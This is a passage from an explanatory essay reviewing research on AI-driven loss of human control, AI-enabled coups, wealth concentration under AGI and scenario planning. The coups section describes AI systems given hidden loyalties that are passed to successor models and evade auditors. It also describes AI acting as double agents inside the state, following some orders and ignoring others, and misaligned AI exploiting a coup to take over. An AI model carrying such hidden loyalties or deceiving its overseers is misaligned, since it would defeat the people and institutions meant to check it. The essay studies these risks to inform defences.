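The most obvious objection to the slow account is that people would own the AI systems, so they would be richer than ever and could use their wealth to protect themselves. When Wiblin raised this, Duvenaud pointed to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but most of the new wealth went to others. Kings likewise once owned nearly everything and ended up as figureheads. In a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's, the human owners might find that nobody respected their property rights, because they would not produce anything or understand the decisions made in their name.

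Duvenaud admits to having no decisive argument here, and thinks people might plausibly keep collecting a small income forever. The historical examples show that owners can lose control of a changing economy, but not that everyone can lose it at once, because aristocrats and kings lost out to other people, such as factory owners and elected politicians.

In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, one critic thought a few people were more likely to gain power than everyone was to lose it, partly because the owners of capital would still be human and would know what their AI systems were doing. A co-author replied that shareholders already know little about the companies they own, and that many chief executives don't seem to understand most of what happens inside theirs. Even a chief executive who noticed a harmful practice, the co-author added, might be unable to end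 it while competitors kept using it. The co-author also said that gradual disempowerment is worrying partly because it makes an outright AI takeover more likely.

The critic agreed that oversight is weak, but said that companies still mostly serve their shareholders and that AI-run companies would presumably also enrich someone. The critic therefore asked for a story, even a crude one, in which every step is plausible and power ends up with AI systems instead of shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. Weak oversight alone does not explain how AI systems would gain power, because inattentive owners can still collect the profits.

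### Would voters stop it?

Duvenaud expects voters to notice and be angry. Politicians would promise to protect jobs and keep humans in charge, then find they had no workable way to do so, because any country that slowed automation would fall behind. Voters would replace one governing party after another without getting the policy they wanted.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects on sociological grounds that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh model only feedback that makes things worse and leave out the resistance that disruptive technology has usually provoked. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers recently went on strike partly over AI. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may organise better than the weavers did.

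Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger worker protection and welfare systems than the United States, and China's government controls companies more tightly, so a single, gradual disempowerment worldwide seems unlikely. Society might instead split between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it. The expectation of very advanced AI could set off serious conflict before the technology arrives.

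This is a good reason to doubt a smooth, uniform decline, but resistance doesn't guarantee that people keep control. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, but in the slow account people are no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI-equipped security forces to be able to suppress a revolt. Protest therefore has its best chance while economies and armies still depend on people. Later conflict might speed up the repression Duvenaud predicts. National differences help only if the countries that keep people in charge can survive alongside those that don't.

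### Would aligned AI advisers stop it?

Another critic in the LessWrong discussion doubted that gradual disempowerment could happen if developers learned to align each AI system with its user at little extra cost. The critic argued that people do not want to be powerless or dead, that they could ask their AI advisers what was likely to happen, and that a truthful adviser would tell them what to do about it.

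One reply is that an AI adviser that follows people's preferences cannot give them wisdom they don't want. Someone may prefer not to question a cherished belief, or may care more about this year's profits than about the next generation's freedom. An adviser could serve those wishes faithfully and the person could still end up miserable. A wiser adviser would have to override some of the person's wishes in favour of others, which begins to look like manipulation. Its developers would also have to decide which wishes counted.

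One person may also be unable to act on good advice. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* uses the analogy of monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have loyal human representatives, who can see that other humans care only about their own growth and security. Loyalty and foresight would not by themselves give them enough power to save the forest.

Competition can make loss of control more likely. Suppose two groups of people have equally capable AI systems. One tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible, and the other gives the same instruction but requires that humans stay in charge. If that requirement makes the second group even slightly less powerful, and only the more powerful group survives, the survivors will be the group whose humans gave up control. This conclusion assumes that only one group can survive. Both could last if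 laws or alliances protect weaker groups, or if human oversight barely reduces a group's power.

Even if most people ignored good advice, those who listened might keep their influence. If only 1% of people used their advisers well, human influence over the future might fall by a factor of a hundred, which would be a terrible but not total loss. That 1% would also be in charge of everyone else. The critics' arguments are better support for the claim that some people would keep control than for the claim that most would.

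### Is losing control bad in itself?

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, the risk analysts Barrett and Baum (2016) assumed that a loss of human control over the future is "not inherently catastrophic". Their fault tree maps the combinations of events that could lead to disaster. In it, a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage causes a catastrophe only if it then acts unsafely. Barrett and Baum called the assumption contestable and said they were not advocating it. They adopted it because it was already common in the literature.

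On this view, losing control matters because of what might follow. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the possibility of failing to align AI made the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation, a figure that includes the chance that alignment succeeds. If people definitely failed as badly as possible, Christiano thought the future would lose close to 100% of its value.

How much of the future's value would survive depends on what one values. Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%, counting both sudden and gradual routes. By doom, Duvenaud means the destruction of almost everything he values, which includes a future in which fairly interesting machines have replaced humanity. The figure would fall to 5% or 10% for someone who considered such a flourishing, competitive world good. This difference would come almost entirely from the moral judgement rather than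 the forecast of events.

Wiblin raised the possibility that some things are valuable whether or not humans endorse them, in which case machines might create a better future than people would. Duvenaud answered that people who kept control could still choose that future later, while people who had lost control could not change course. This is a strong argument against giving up control by accident, but it is weaker if humans would use their control badly or selfishly refuse to make room for other beings whose lives mattered just as much.

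Losing control could also be bad even if nothing terrible follows. Some political philosophers hold that a person is unfree whenever someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their life, however kindly that power is used. People living comfortably under AI systems that could harm them at any time would be unfree in this sense. Bales takes no position on that theory and leaves open whether some forms of disempowerment might be desirable. Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control of society is different from a democracy losing it. If the harm is that people no longer govern themselves, most of the dictator's subjects were already suffering it before the dictator lost control.

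## How could a small group use AI to take control of the world?

Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but the units chosen to storm the Russian parliament building refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems had been able to carry out the attack, the plotters could have gone ahead without the soldiers.

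### Why power has needed cooperation

Hadshar explained the mechanism to 80,000 Hours in terms of bargaining power. A regime can lock people up, but it can't separate them from their ability to work, so even people with no money have something the powerful need. Large projects need many workers. According to 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone who wants to launch a coup or invade a country also has to find many willing helpers, which in Hadshar's words "puts a limit on how crazy your project can be".

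Money doesn't easily remove this limit today. A billionaire has to find people who have the right skills and are willing to do the work. Organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size, and a new worker takes about twenty years to grow up. AI workers have none of these drawbacks, because anyone with enough computing power can copy them immediately and put them on almost any task. Hadshar therefore expects wealth to turn into power, and power back into wealth, much faster than now, although a shortage of computing power could slow this.

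Cheap AI labour would concentrate power only if some people had much more of it than others. Hadshar expects it to be distributed very unequally, partly because rich people can buy more computing power and partly because the best AI may be well ahead of the rest. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still, could create a large gap. But this process might slow down and let other developers catch up, or competition might give many people access to equally good models. A takeover of this kind therefore requires both AI that can replace the people whose refusal would matter and a small group that controls far more of it than anyone else.

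The same reasoning applies to leaders who already hold office. Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that human limitations still constrained earlier expansions of American presidential power, and that AI removes those limitations. Hadshar told Qureshi in an interview that checks and balances evolved over centuries to suit human speeds and abilities, and that it isn't clear they will work at the speed of AI.

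### Loyal AI, secretly loyal AI and exclusive access

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three risk factors for a small group seizing power. AI systems might be openly loyal to particular people, they might be secretly loyal to them, or a few people might have exclusive access to the strongest systems.

The danger of open loyalty comes mainly from heads of state, who already have the authority to decide how the government uses AI. They could push for military and administrative systems that obey them personally instead of the constitution. A crisis might not come until years later, when the leader cancels an election and finds that most of the government's workforce is willing to break the law. Many of the civil servants and court staff who would have objected may have lost their jobs to AI, and the systems that replaced them may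 have no way to report abuses.

A leader using AI to seize power would not need to automate the whole army. According to 80,000 Hours, a few battalions have sometimes seized power without any technological advantage by persuading other forces not to intervene. A modest automated force might do the same if the remaining human soldiers thought resistance was hopeless or that someone else would resist first.

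Secret loyalty is more useful to people who have no right to command an army. The head of an AI company might tell the systems that carry out its research to build a hidden loyalty into their successors, which would then build it into theirs. This becomes dangerous when the company supplies the government, especially if its lead leaves the government few other suppliers. The systems could help seize power without anything that looks like a coup, by following some orders and ignoring others.

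The plotter needs auditors to miss the hidden loyalty in every generation of the technology, and one discovery could expose the whole plan. The auditors' task is much harder if the only AI good enough to find the loyalty comes from the company that planted it. Any round of training could also remove the loyalty, and the plotter can't ask many colleagues to check whether it's still there.

With exclusive access, a group doesn't need anyone else to adopt its AI. It could use AI that no defender can match to break into many military systems at once and disable them or turn them on the government. The 80,000 Hours profile also describes an "overwhelming cognitive advantage", in which a group's AI workforce is so large and capable that one country, or perhaps all the others together, could not withstand it. The group might use superhuman strategy and persuasion to convince others to give up power,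 or secretly build an army. Hadshar presents such an advantage as the more speculative possibility, since it requires a very large intelligence explosion.

Each risk factor calls for a different defence. Rules that government AI must obey the law would restrict an ambitious president but do little about a company that kept its best systems to itself. Wider access to those systems would reduce the company's advantage without changing the president's chain of command. The profile describes audits for hidden loyalties and better security inside AI companies as fairly achievable, but warns that people in authority might remove a safeguard as soon as it got in their way.

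### Power grabs combined with money and confusion

Mature democracies almost never suffer coups, and Hadshar expects something messier than a sudden takeover. The profile describes three dynamics: power grabs, economic forces that make some actors enormously rich, and interference with people's ability to understand what is happening. The experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which matters most. Hadshar worries most about these dynamics combining, since control of a government or a leading company brings money and influence over information, and both make the next power grab easier.

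In the interview, Hadshar describes how this could happen without robot armies. A few companies and governments acquire AI workforces equivalent to many millions of tireless employees, while other organisations stay the same size. The leaders use their advantage much as organisations do now, but more effectively. They turn public opinion against their opponents and offer other powerful actors things they want in return for being left alone. Gradually, fewer organisations have any say over which AI systems to build and who benefits from them.

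Power may also become concentrated inside those organisations, as AI systems loyal to the people at the top replace the staff, and one faction may defeat another. If power shifts far enough towards these organisations and then towards their leaders, a handful of people will make the political decisions that matter. Without that second shift, a fairly broad set of organisations will govern, and elections will still stop mattering much.

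Almost nobody wants a small group to take control of the world. Most of today's powerful people would lose out to whoever won, so they have as much reason as anyone to prevent it. Hadshar agrees, and 80,000 Hours counts this as one of the main grounds for optimism. But people can only act together against a danger they can see. Technology might change too fast for them to follow, or the people gaining power might deliberately spread confusion and undermine the tools that others use to make sense of events. In the Apex AI story, citizens ask their AI advisers whether two dominant companies should merge. Most of those advisers are cheaper versions of the two companies' own models, and they argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest.

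Confusion could keep millions of voters from noticing a power grab, but it is less likely to fool rival companies and governments, which have strong reasons to investigate and may have good AI systems of their own. The group's chances therefore depend heavily on who its competitors are and how far behind they have fallen.

### Who could do it?

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter, Torges (2026) estimates the chance of success for the leader of the most advanced autocracy, the leader of the most advanced democracy, the heads of leading AI companies, and coalitions between them. Torges leaves out terrorist groups, individual military or intelligence officers and international organisations, which seem less likely to succeed.

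Each estimate is the probability that a route ends with fewer than 25 people in control of the future. Torges counts a group as in control if it can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove it. This includes a group that sets the goals of the AI systems running the world and then steps back. All the estimates assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve alignment in time.

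**An autocratic leader** has the least to do at home. Such a leader already faces few checks, has firm control of the armed forces, and could fairly easily take direct control of the country's AI. The problem is that the most advanced democracies are ahead in most aspects of the technology. The autocracy would have to overtake them and be first to build AI capable of taking over the world. It might do this in several ways:

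- steal trained models and the research secrets behind them
- sabotage its competitors' AI projects
- find a different technical approach that leapfrogs theirs
- put AI to use faster, especially in the government and the military
- invest enormous sums with fewer regulatory constraints
- build up its industry so fast that its economy outgrows the rest of the world

Torges gives this route a 2% to 10% chance. The countries in front could respond with export controls, tighter security, cyberattacks or more public investment. The autocracy's chances improve if superintelligence takes a long time to arrive. Industrial capacity could then matter more than an early research lead, and autocracies tend to have higher savings rates and fewer regulatory barriers. Torges expects an autocracy that got ahead to have strong incentives to make its position permanent, either by force or by defending itself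 while its economy outgrew everyone else's.

**A democratic leader** may already govern the country that is ahead in AI, but courts, legislators, voters and officers keep the leader from absolute power. AI that is openly loyal to the leader would weaken these checks from inside the state. However, private companies own the best systems, so the leader may not control them. Torges judges that the two largest routes are an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company, and an autocracy overtaking the democracies.

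An alliance between a government and an AI company would be dangerous because it would combine the government's soldiers and legal authority with the company's AI, and remove the important check that each normally places on the other. Torges's estimate would include such an alliance only if the whole coalition stayed within the limit of 25 people. A government might also take control of the company. One reader of Cotra's essay on AI companies thought partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Nationalisation might give the executive branch great influence over what the most advanced AI systems are trained to do.

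**The head of an AI company** would start without an army or a country. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the pace of AI progress, explains how a company might still gain the upper hand. The leading companies have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, but if AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months could become a huge difference in ability. For example, if one company were three months ahead when research became twenty times faster, its lead would be worth five years of progress at the old pace.

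A company with a large lead in AI could sell its systems to the government. Police and armed forces might have to buy them, since only that company's AI could protect them against AI of similar strength. If the systems obeyed the chief executive instead of the normal chain of command, they would in effect be double agents within the state. Or the company could keep its best systems and use them to develop weapons that threatened the country's military.

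Torges puts company-led routes at only about 8% combined. The main obstacle is the company's home government, which can notice the threat and is strong enough to stop it. The company's data centres sit on some country's territory and use its electricity, and its chips are made by other firms with their own interests. A government could cut off the power or send in the police without having superintelligence itself. Rival companies would also have strong reasons to warn it.

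These obstacles are strongest early on. A government that depends on the company for its cyber defences may hesitate to shut it down, and the company's supporters could argue that doing so would help a foreign rival win. Cotra proposes a law requiring the company to sell every model it uses internally, which would make its lead less useful. Cotra would also require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to prevent secret changes. An outside body would need to check compliance with both rules.

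**The leaders of the most powerful states** might instead make a deal to share control of the world. Torges adds this route because neither *AI-enabled coups* nor Hadshar's profile covers it. Unlike in the other routes, no country has to defeat its strongest rivals, because their leaders are part of the deal. The leaders would still have to overcome resistance at home, and each would need some assurance that the others would not break the deal once their AI improved.

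### From one country to the world

A group that takes complete control of the United States or China is still far from ruling the world. Unless rival leaders make a deal, the group also needs a decisive strategic advantage over every other state. Torges puts the chance that a country achieves such an advantage at about 70% but is fairly uncertain about this figure. He uses it as a background assumption for the routes to world control and does not argue for it directly.

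Nuclear weapons are the clearest reason to doubt that a big lead in AI would be enough to take control of the world. A state facing conquest could threaten to destroy the attacker's cities, and it might need only a few surviving missiles to make the threat believable. The attacker would have to find or disable nearly all of the state's nuclear weapons, intercept whatever it launched, or persuade its government to give in.

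Space may offer a way to take control of the world. An episode of Forethought's podcast, summarised in its *ForeWord* (2026), examines whether the United States could use its dominance in rocket launches to escape nuclear deterrence. Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, and Tom Davidson discuss how SpaceX could give the country around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. With that capacity, the United States might be able to put a large network of missile interceptors in orbit and keep its rivals out of space. Rivals could fight back by jamming or hacking the satellites, attacking them with lasers from the ground, or striking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it.

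A small group that had just seized power might risk nuclear war for world domination where a government that answers to voters and allies might well hesitate. But the group would also have a great deal to lose, and its survival would depend on an untested defence.

A country could also take control without war by growing its economy much faster than the rest of the world. If a country that started with a quarter of world income grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would produce more than everyone else combined after about five years and 99% of the total after about 25. Torges notes that Davidson considers a bloc of democracies the most likely to grow this way, though any state with enough industrial capacity could in principle attempt it.

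This arithmetic leaves out most of the political obstacles. The growing country has to keep its technology to itself for decades, and it may need land, minerals or customers that other countries can refuse to provide. Its neighbours will see their share of world output shrink every year, and they could copy the technology, form an alliance or attack while they still have a chance. According to Hadshar's profile, one actor could outgrow the world, but only with a very determined and well-coordinated effort.

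Sceptics also doubt that AI would make it easy to take control by force. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that seizing hard power is much more difficult than many people in AI safety suggest. Steckler is responding to the idea that rogue AI systems could overthrow governments, but the objection also applies to a company executive with no troops. It applies less to a head of state, who already commands an army and needs AI mainly to make sure that the army obeys. Both the executive and the head of state would still have to deal with other countries' armies.

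### What the 23% figure means

Torges's total of about 23% is the sum of the midpoints of the ranges for the individual routes. Most of it comes from routes that involve a head of government. The route in which an autocracy overtakes the democracies has a range of 2% to 10%, so it contributes 6 percentage points, about a quarter of the total.

Adding the routes' probabilities together makes sense as long as each possible future belongs to only one route. For example, a president who relied on a company's help should not count both as a democratic leader acting alone and as part of a coalition. Using midpoints is more questionable. If someone thinks the true chance for the autocracy is probably 3% or 4%, and only occasionally imagines it as high as 10%, the average will be below 6%. Torges accepts that the total could reasonably be a few points lower. Less likely routes that the essay doesn't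 cover might instead raise it to around 25%.

The ranges come from Torges's intuitions and a simple quantitative model whose inputs are more detailed intuitions. The model can help keep the estimates consistent with one another, but it isn't independent evidence that they are right.

Torges acknowledges that changing the 70% assumption could have a large effect. If the figure is a simple multiplier, someone who thought nuclear deterrence would probably hold, and therefore gave 35% instead, would have to halve the estimate for every route except the deal between states. Much of the disagreement about human takeover may therefore be about nuclear deterrence and industrial growth, even among people who agree on how easily AI could subvert a government.

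Torges's figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved in time. If someone gives that combination a 50% chance, the figure contributes about 11.5 percentage points to their overall estimate. Futures in which alignment isn't solved would need a separate estimate, and a human takeover might go differently in them. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that anyone attempting such a coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because the plotter has to trust AI systems to carry out the coup and can't easily use other people to supervise them. Torges's assumption that alignment is solved removes this danger, but real plotters could not be sure it was gone.

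The 23% total also excludes any concentration of power that nobody deliberately seizes, such as a few owners ending up in control of the world because everyone else had slowly become irrelevant. It also depends on the limit of 25 people. A limit of five would lower the probability, and the current limit excludes a permanent regime of two hundred officials and executives, although everyone else would have no more say under it than under a single dictator.

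## Could extreme concentration of wealth be a catastrophe without a seizure of power?

A few people could come to own nearly everything without anyone breaking the law. Most people live mainly on wages, so even those who own nothing get a share of what the economy produces. If AI and robots could do the same work more cheaply, that share would shrink, and income would go mainly to the owners of machines, companies and land.

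### What would happen to wages?

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats work as a collection of small tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can take on harder tasks. This makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of work that only people can do, but it also crowds workers into the tasks that remain. Building up capital, such as machines, factories and software, pushes wages up because it makes workers scarcer relative to capital.

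In this model, a unit of capital and a unit of labour are equally good at any task that machines can do. Workers earn more than machines only while

share of tasks that machines can do < *K* / (*K* + *L*)

where *K* is the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Korinek and Suh work through a case with these amounts. Total wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85% as automation nears the threshold. Years of rising wages would therefore not show that workers were safe.

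Korinek and Suh then simulate four scenarios in which capital grows as well:

| Scenario | How far automation goes | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and some tasks always remain | They rise roughly in step with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
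| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after five years | They collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail remains | They collapse, then start growing again around year nine, once enough capital has built up |

In the AGI scenarios, a worker's wage ends up equal to the return on a machine that does the same work. That wage stays flat while output grows by 18% a year, so labour's share of total income falls towards zero. The Yale economist Restrepo (2025) similarly expects wages to settle at the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker.

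Wages might fall too low for people to live on. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) quotes a guess by the researcher Matthew Barnett that there is about a one in three chance of wages crashing below subsistence level before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125.

One reason for doubt is that labour's share of income has held up through two centuries of technological revolutions. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* concludes from this that even a convincing account of how AI will automate most tasks does not show that labour's share will go to zero. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, wages can grow forever if enough tasks remain for humans and capital accumulates fast enough. People might also insist on human priests and judges, and enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages rising even when machines could do everything. But scarce minerals or land could limit the building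 of new machines. When Korinek and Suh add a scarce resource like these to their business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about ten years.

Another objection appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* discusses a tool that Séb Krier of Google DeepMind built to illustrate this. The principle implies that people would always have something useful to do, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum wage for doing it, and Krier acknowledges that comparative advantage isn't enough to ensure that people flourish.

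### Why ownership would become more unequal

A wage collapse is a disaster only for people who own little capital. In Korinek and Suh's model, a single representative household does all the work and owns all the capital. When wages collapse, it loses its pay but receives the income from the machines, so it becomes much richer overall.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) consider who those people would be. They start from Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or some other shock interrupts it. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. Tools such as hammers lose value when there are too few workers to use them, so when the rich accumulated capital, returns fell and wages rose. Once robots can use the tools, this correction stops working.

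Wealth is already much more unequal than income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. By Trammell and Patel's figures, it is 0.42 for income in the United States before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1% of households own 54% of the public shares that American households hold, and the poorest half own 1%.

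Poorer families who have wealth tend to hold it in their homes, and an ordinary house in Kansas City does not help make robots. The companies most likely to profit from AI are often private, so small investors cannot buy shares in them directly. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

New fortunes have also tended to displace old ones because entrepreneurs without much money could start successful companies. If AI systems do the inventing and managing, the owners of those systems collect the profits instead. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import equipment that underused workers could operate.

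### A worked example

Suppose a small group of owners holds 20% of all wealth and everyone else holds 80%. Nobody earns wages. Both groups earn a 10% return on their wealth each year, but the owners reinvest the whole return, while everyone else spends seven percentage points of it and reinvests three.

The owners' fortune grows by 10% a year and everyone else's by 3%, so the ratio of the first to the second grows by about 6.8% a year (1.10/1.03 ≈ 1.068) and doubles roughly every 10.5 years. The owners hold half of all wealth after 21 years and about 87% after 50.

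Nobody has taken anything from anyone, but after 50 years the owners' wealth is 117 times what it was, while everyone else's wealth and spending are about 4.4 times what they were.

Small changes to the example make a large difference:

| Change | Owners' share after 50 years |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Owners earn 12% instead of 10% | 94% |
| The state takes 2% of the owners' wealth each year, and everyone else spends the money | 73%, and still rising |
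| The state takes the same 2%, but everyone else saves the money | 58%, levelling off near 71% |
| Everyone else reinvests all of their returns too | 20%, with no further change |

The last case is unrealistic, because people without wages need their returns to live on. Redistributing wealth once would not help for long either. If the state cut the owners' share from 20% to 10% at the start, their share would be back at 20% in about 12 years.

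In practice, owners would differ, and some would spend their fortunes, give them away or divide them among many children. Those who spent their fortunes would have almost no way to earn them back in a world without wages. Trammell and Patel expect the remaining wealth to pass to those who saved most and invested well, and they think trusts that stop heirs from spending the money could become more common.

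### How far would it go, and could taxes stop it?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income, but not that the share must approach 100%. He points out that capital can outgrow labour forever only if the next machine always earns more than it costs to own. Fast progress raises that cost because machines become obsolete sooner. If equipment loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, every new machine must earn at least 33% a year, however many machines already exist. If new machines earn less than that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

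Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios meet this condition by assumption, because a unit of capital keeps producing half its own value every year. Putting Albrecht's 30% and 3% into their growth formula would cut long-run growth from 18% to about 8.5%, but accumulation would continue. It is unclear whether returns would stay that high as land, energy and customer demand ran short. With a capital share of 70%, inequality could still be great, though wages would let more people save.

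Owners might also be unable to charge much for something extremely plentiful. In a thought experiment reported in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026), the economist Garett Jones imagines machines so abundant that they are as free to use as air, leaving their owners with no income. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Dos Capital*, a review of the debate, that labour would then be worthless too, since the free machines could replace it. Most income would presumably go to the owners of whatever was still scarce.

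Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a steeply progressive tax on capital in every country. Albrecht answers that people who earn less from saving will save less, so companies will have fewer machines and workers will earn lower wages. This objection is serious while wages still matter, but Mowshowitz notes that once machines have replaced nearly all labour, hardly any wages are left to protect.

Other taxes have different weaknesses. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared out equally, would not discourage saving, but Trammell and Patel expect capital to keep concentrating under it. Land cannot be moved abroad to avoid a tax, but natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, which limits what a government could collect.

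An international agreement to tax capital would be hard to maintain because capital could move quickly. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital after around a decade at a 5% return, but within a year at a 100% return. A tax haven might also outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it.

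Keeping everyone comfortable would be much easier than stopping wealth from concentrating. In the worked example, taking 1% of the owners' wealth in year 50 would nearly double what everyone else could spend. Mowshowitz would happily live in a world where other people owned galaxies, if everyone had plenty and could enjoy it in peace. But he accepts that great wealth tends to turn into power.

### When does inequality become an existential matter?

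Concentrated wealth can be unjust without permanently ruining humanity's future. It becomes an existential matter when people can no longer change who owns what or limit what the owners do. That could happen if the owners used their money to gain lasting control over lawmakers, courts and the AI systems that enforce the law, or if governments stopped needing their citizens.

Duvenaud and Hadshar also warn about the loss of that need, which Drago and Laine call the "intelligence curse". Drago and Laine extend the argument to companies, which treat workers well partly because good workers are hard to replace. Parents may still want human teachers for their children, but a state that draws its revenue from AI has less reason to pay for schools.

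The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government funded by oil doesn't need a productive population. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because an oil state still needs some people to run its industry, army and administration, and its oil may run out.

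Oil states have differed widely from one another, however. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of about $8,000 per person, and each had the same autocrat in power from the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers choose their policies partly according to what threatens their hold on power. If so, a ruler whom nobody could threaten would have one less reason to adopt policies like Oman's.

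Norway has done better still. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, and its democracy remains strong. Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil. Research that Drago and Laine cite found that countries with fairly high levels of democracy avoided the political damage that oil did elsewhere. This suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall. But oil supplies only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, so the government still depends on its people's work, and no country has yet tested whether democracy lasts when that dependence ends.

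In the better outcome Drago and Laine describe, society resembles a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but hardly anyone can improve their social position. A person's status might depend on having had an uncle on OpenAI's technical staff. In a worse outcome, AI trillionaires with almost unlimited power form a permanent aristocracy.

People might have the same income in two societies where wealth is extremely concentrated. In the first, their income is a legal right that courts enforce against even the richest owner, and they can criticise the owners, organise against them and vote for a larger share. In the second, the income is a gift that anyone who causes trouble may lose, and their grandchildren would be just as dependent. The first society could still decide to become more equal, while the second would have no peaceful way to do so.

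### Could a permanent underclass coexist with democracy?

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, July 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak discusses the fear that AI will create a "permanent underclass" of people who own little and can no longer work their way up. Barak thinks such an underclass is "not tenable" as long as democracy survives, because few politicians in either main American party are committed to free markets at any cost, and dislike of AI unites voters who agree on little else. If most voters suffered, he argues, the government would have to respond.

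Redistribution should also be easier in some ways than it is today. Governments now hesitate to tax high earners partly because they want people to work hard and start companies, and Trammell and Patel note that this reason would disappear. But Drago and Laine cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which concludes that large reductions in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse or plague, and almost never from deliberate political choice. Voters could prevent poverty with a small tax, but they would need a reduction on that scale to keep ownership widely spread.

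Barak takes the possible loss of democracy seriously, partly because legislatures and courts have adopted AI more slowly than the executive. As a remedy, Barak proposes giving oversight bodies, journalists and ordinary citizens powerful AI of their own.

A deeper reply is that democracy itself may depend on the value of labour. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, whose account Trammell and Patel discuss, argue that industrialisation helped democracy spread because it gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise. If labour loses its value, workers may lose political power as well as income, and voters might then be unable to stop an underclass from forming.

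Trammell and Patel answer that people can have power through their ability to destroy things, even if nobody needs them to produce anything. They compare power to fitness, which was once a by-product of physical work and which desk workers can get at the gym instead. A society might likewise find deliberate ways to give its citizens enough power to demand a say in its laws.

Jan Kulveit's work on gradual disempowerment covers the state's declining need for people. In a comment on the essay, he objects that biological weapons threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If such threats worked, the state would have a strong reason to confine or reduce its population. This objection seems right about weapons, which would be a terrible foundation for democracy in any case.

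Spreading ownership of capital is a more promising way to give citizens power, and Trammell and Patel favour it partly for this reason. Citizens who owned a real share of the machines would not depend on a yearly payment that the government could cancel. But a share in a robot factory is worth something only if someone will enforce the owner's claim to it. The same is true of billionaires' shares, so whoever controls the police and the army could take the wealth of both citizens and billionaires.

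## How are sets of alternative AGI futures constructed?

From 2008 to 2020, a flu pandemic topped the British government's risk register. Then COVID-19 spread through people who had no symptoms, which the flu plans had not anticipated, and the response was ineffective. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue against preparing for one particular future, since even the most probable scenario is unlikely to happen as predicted. A detailed narrative such as *AI 2027* follows only one of many possible futures. Planners who want measures that would help in most futures need a set of scenarios.

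Analysts can build a set by crossing two uncertainties, by combining many uncertainties at once, or by asking people to act out the decisions.

### Crossing two uncertainties

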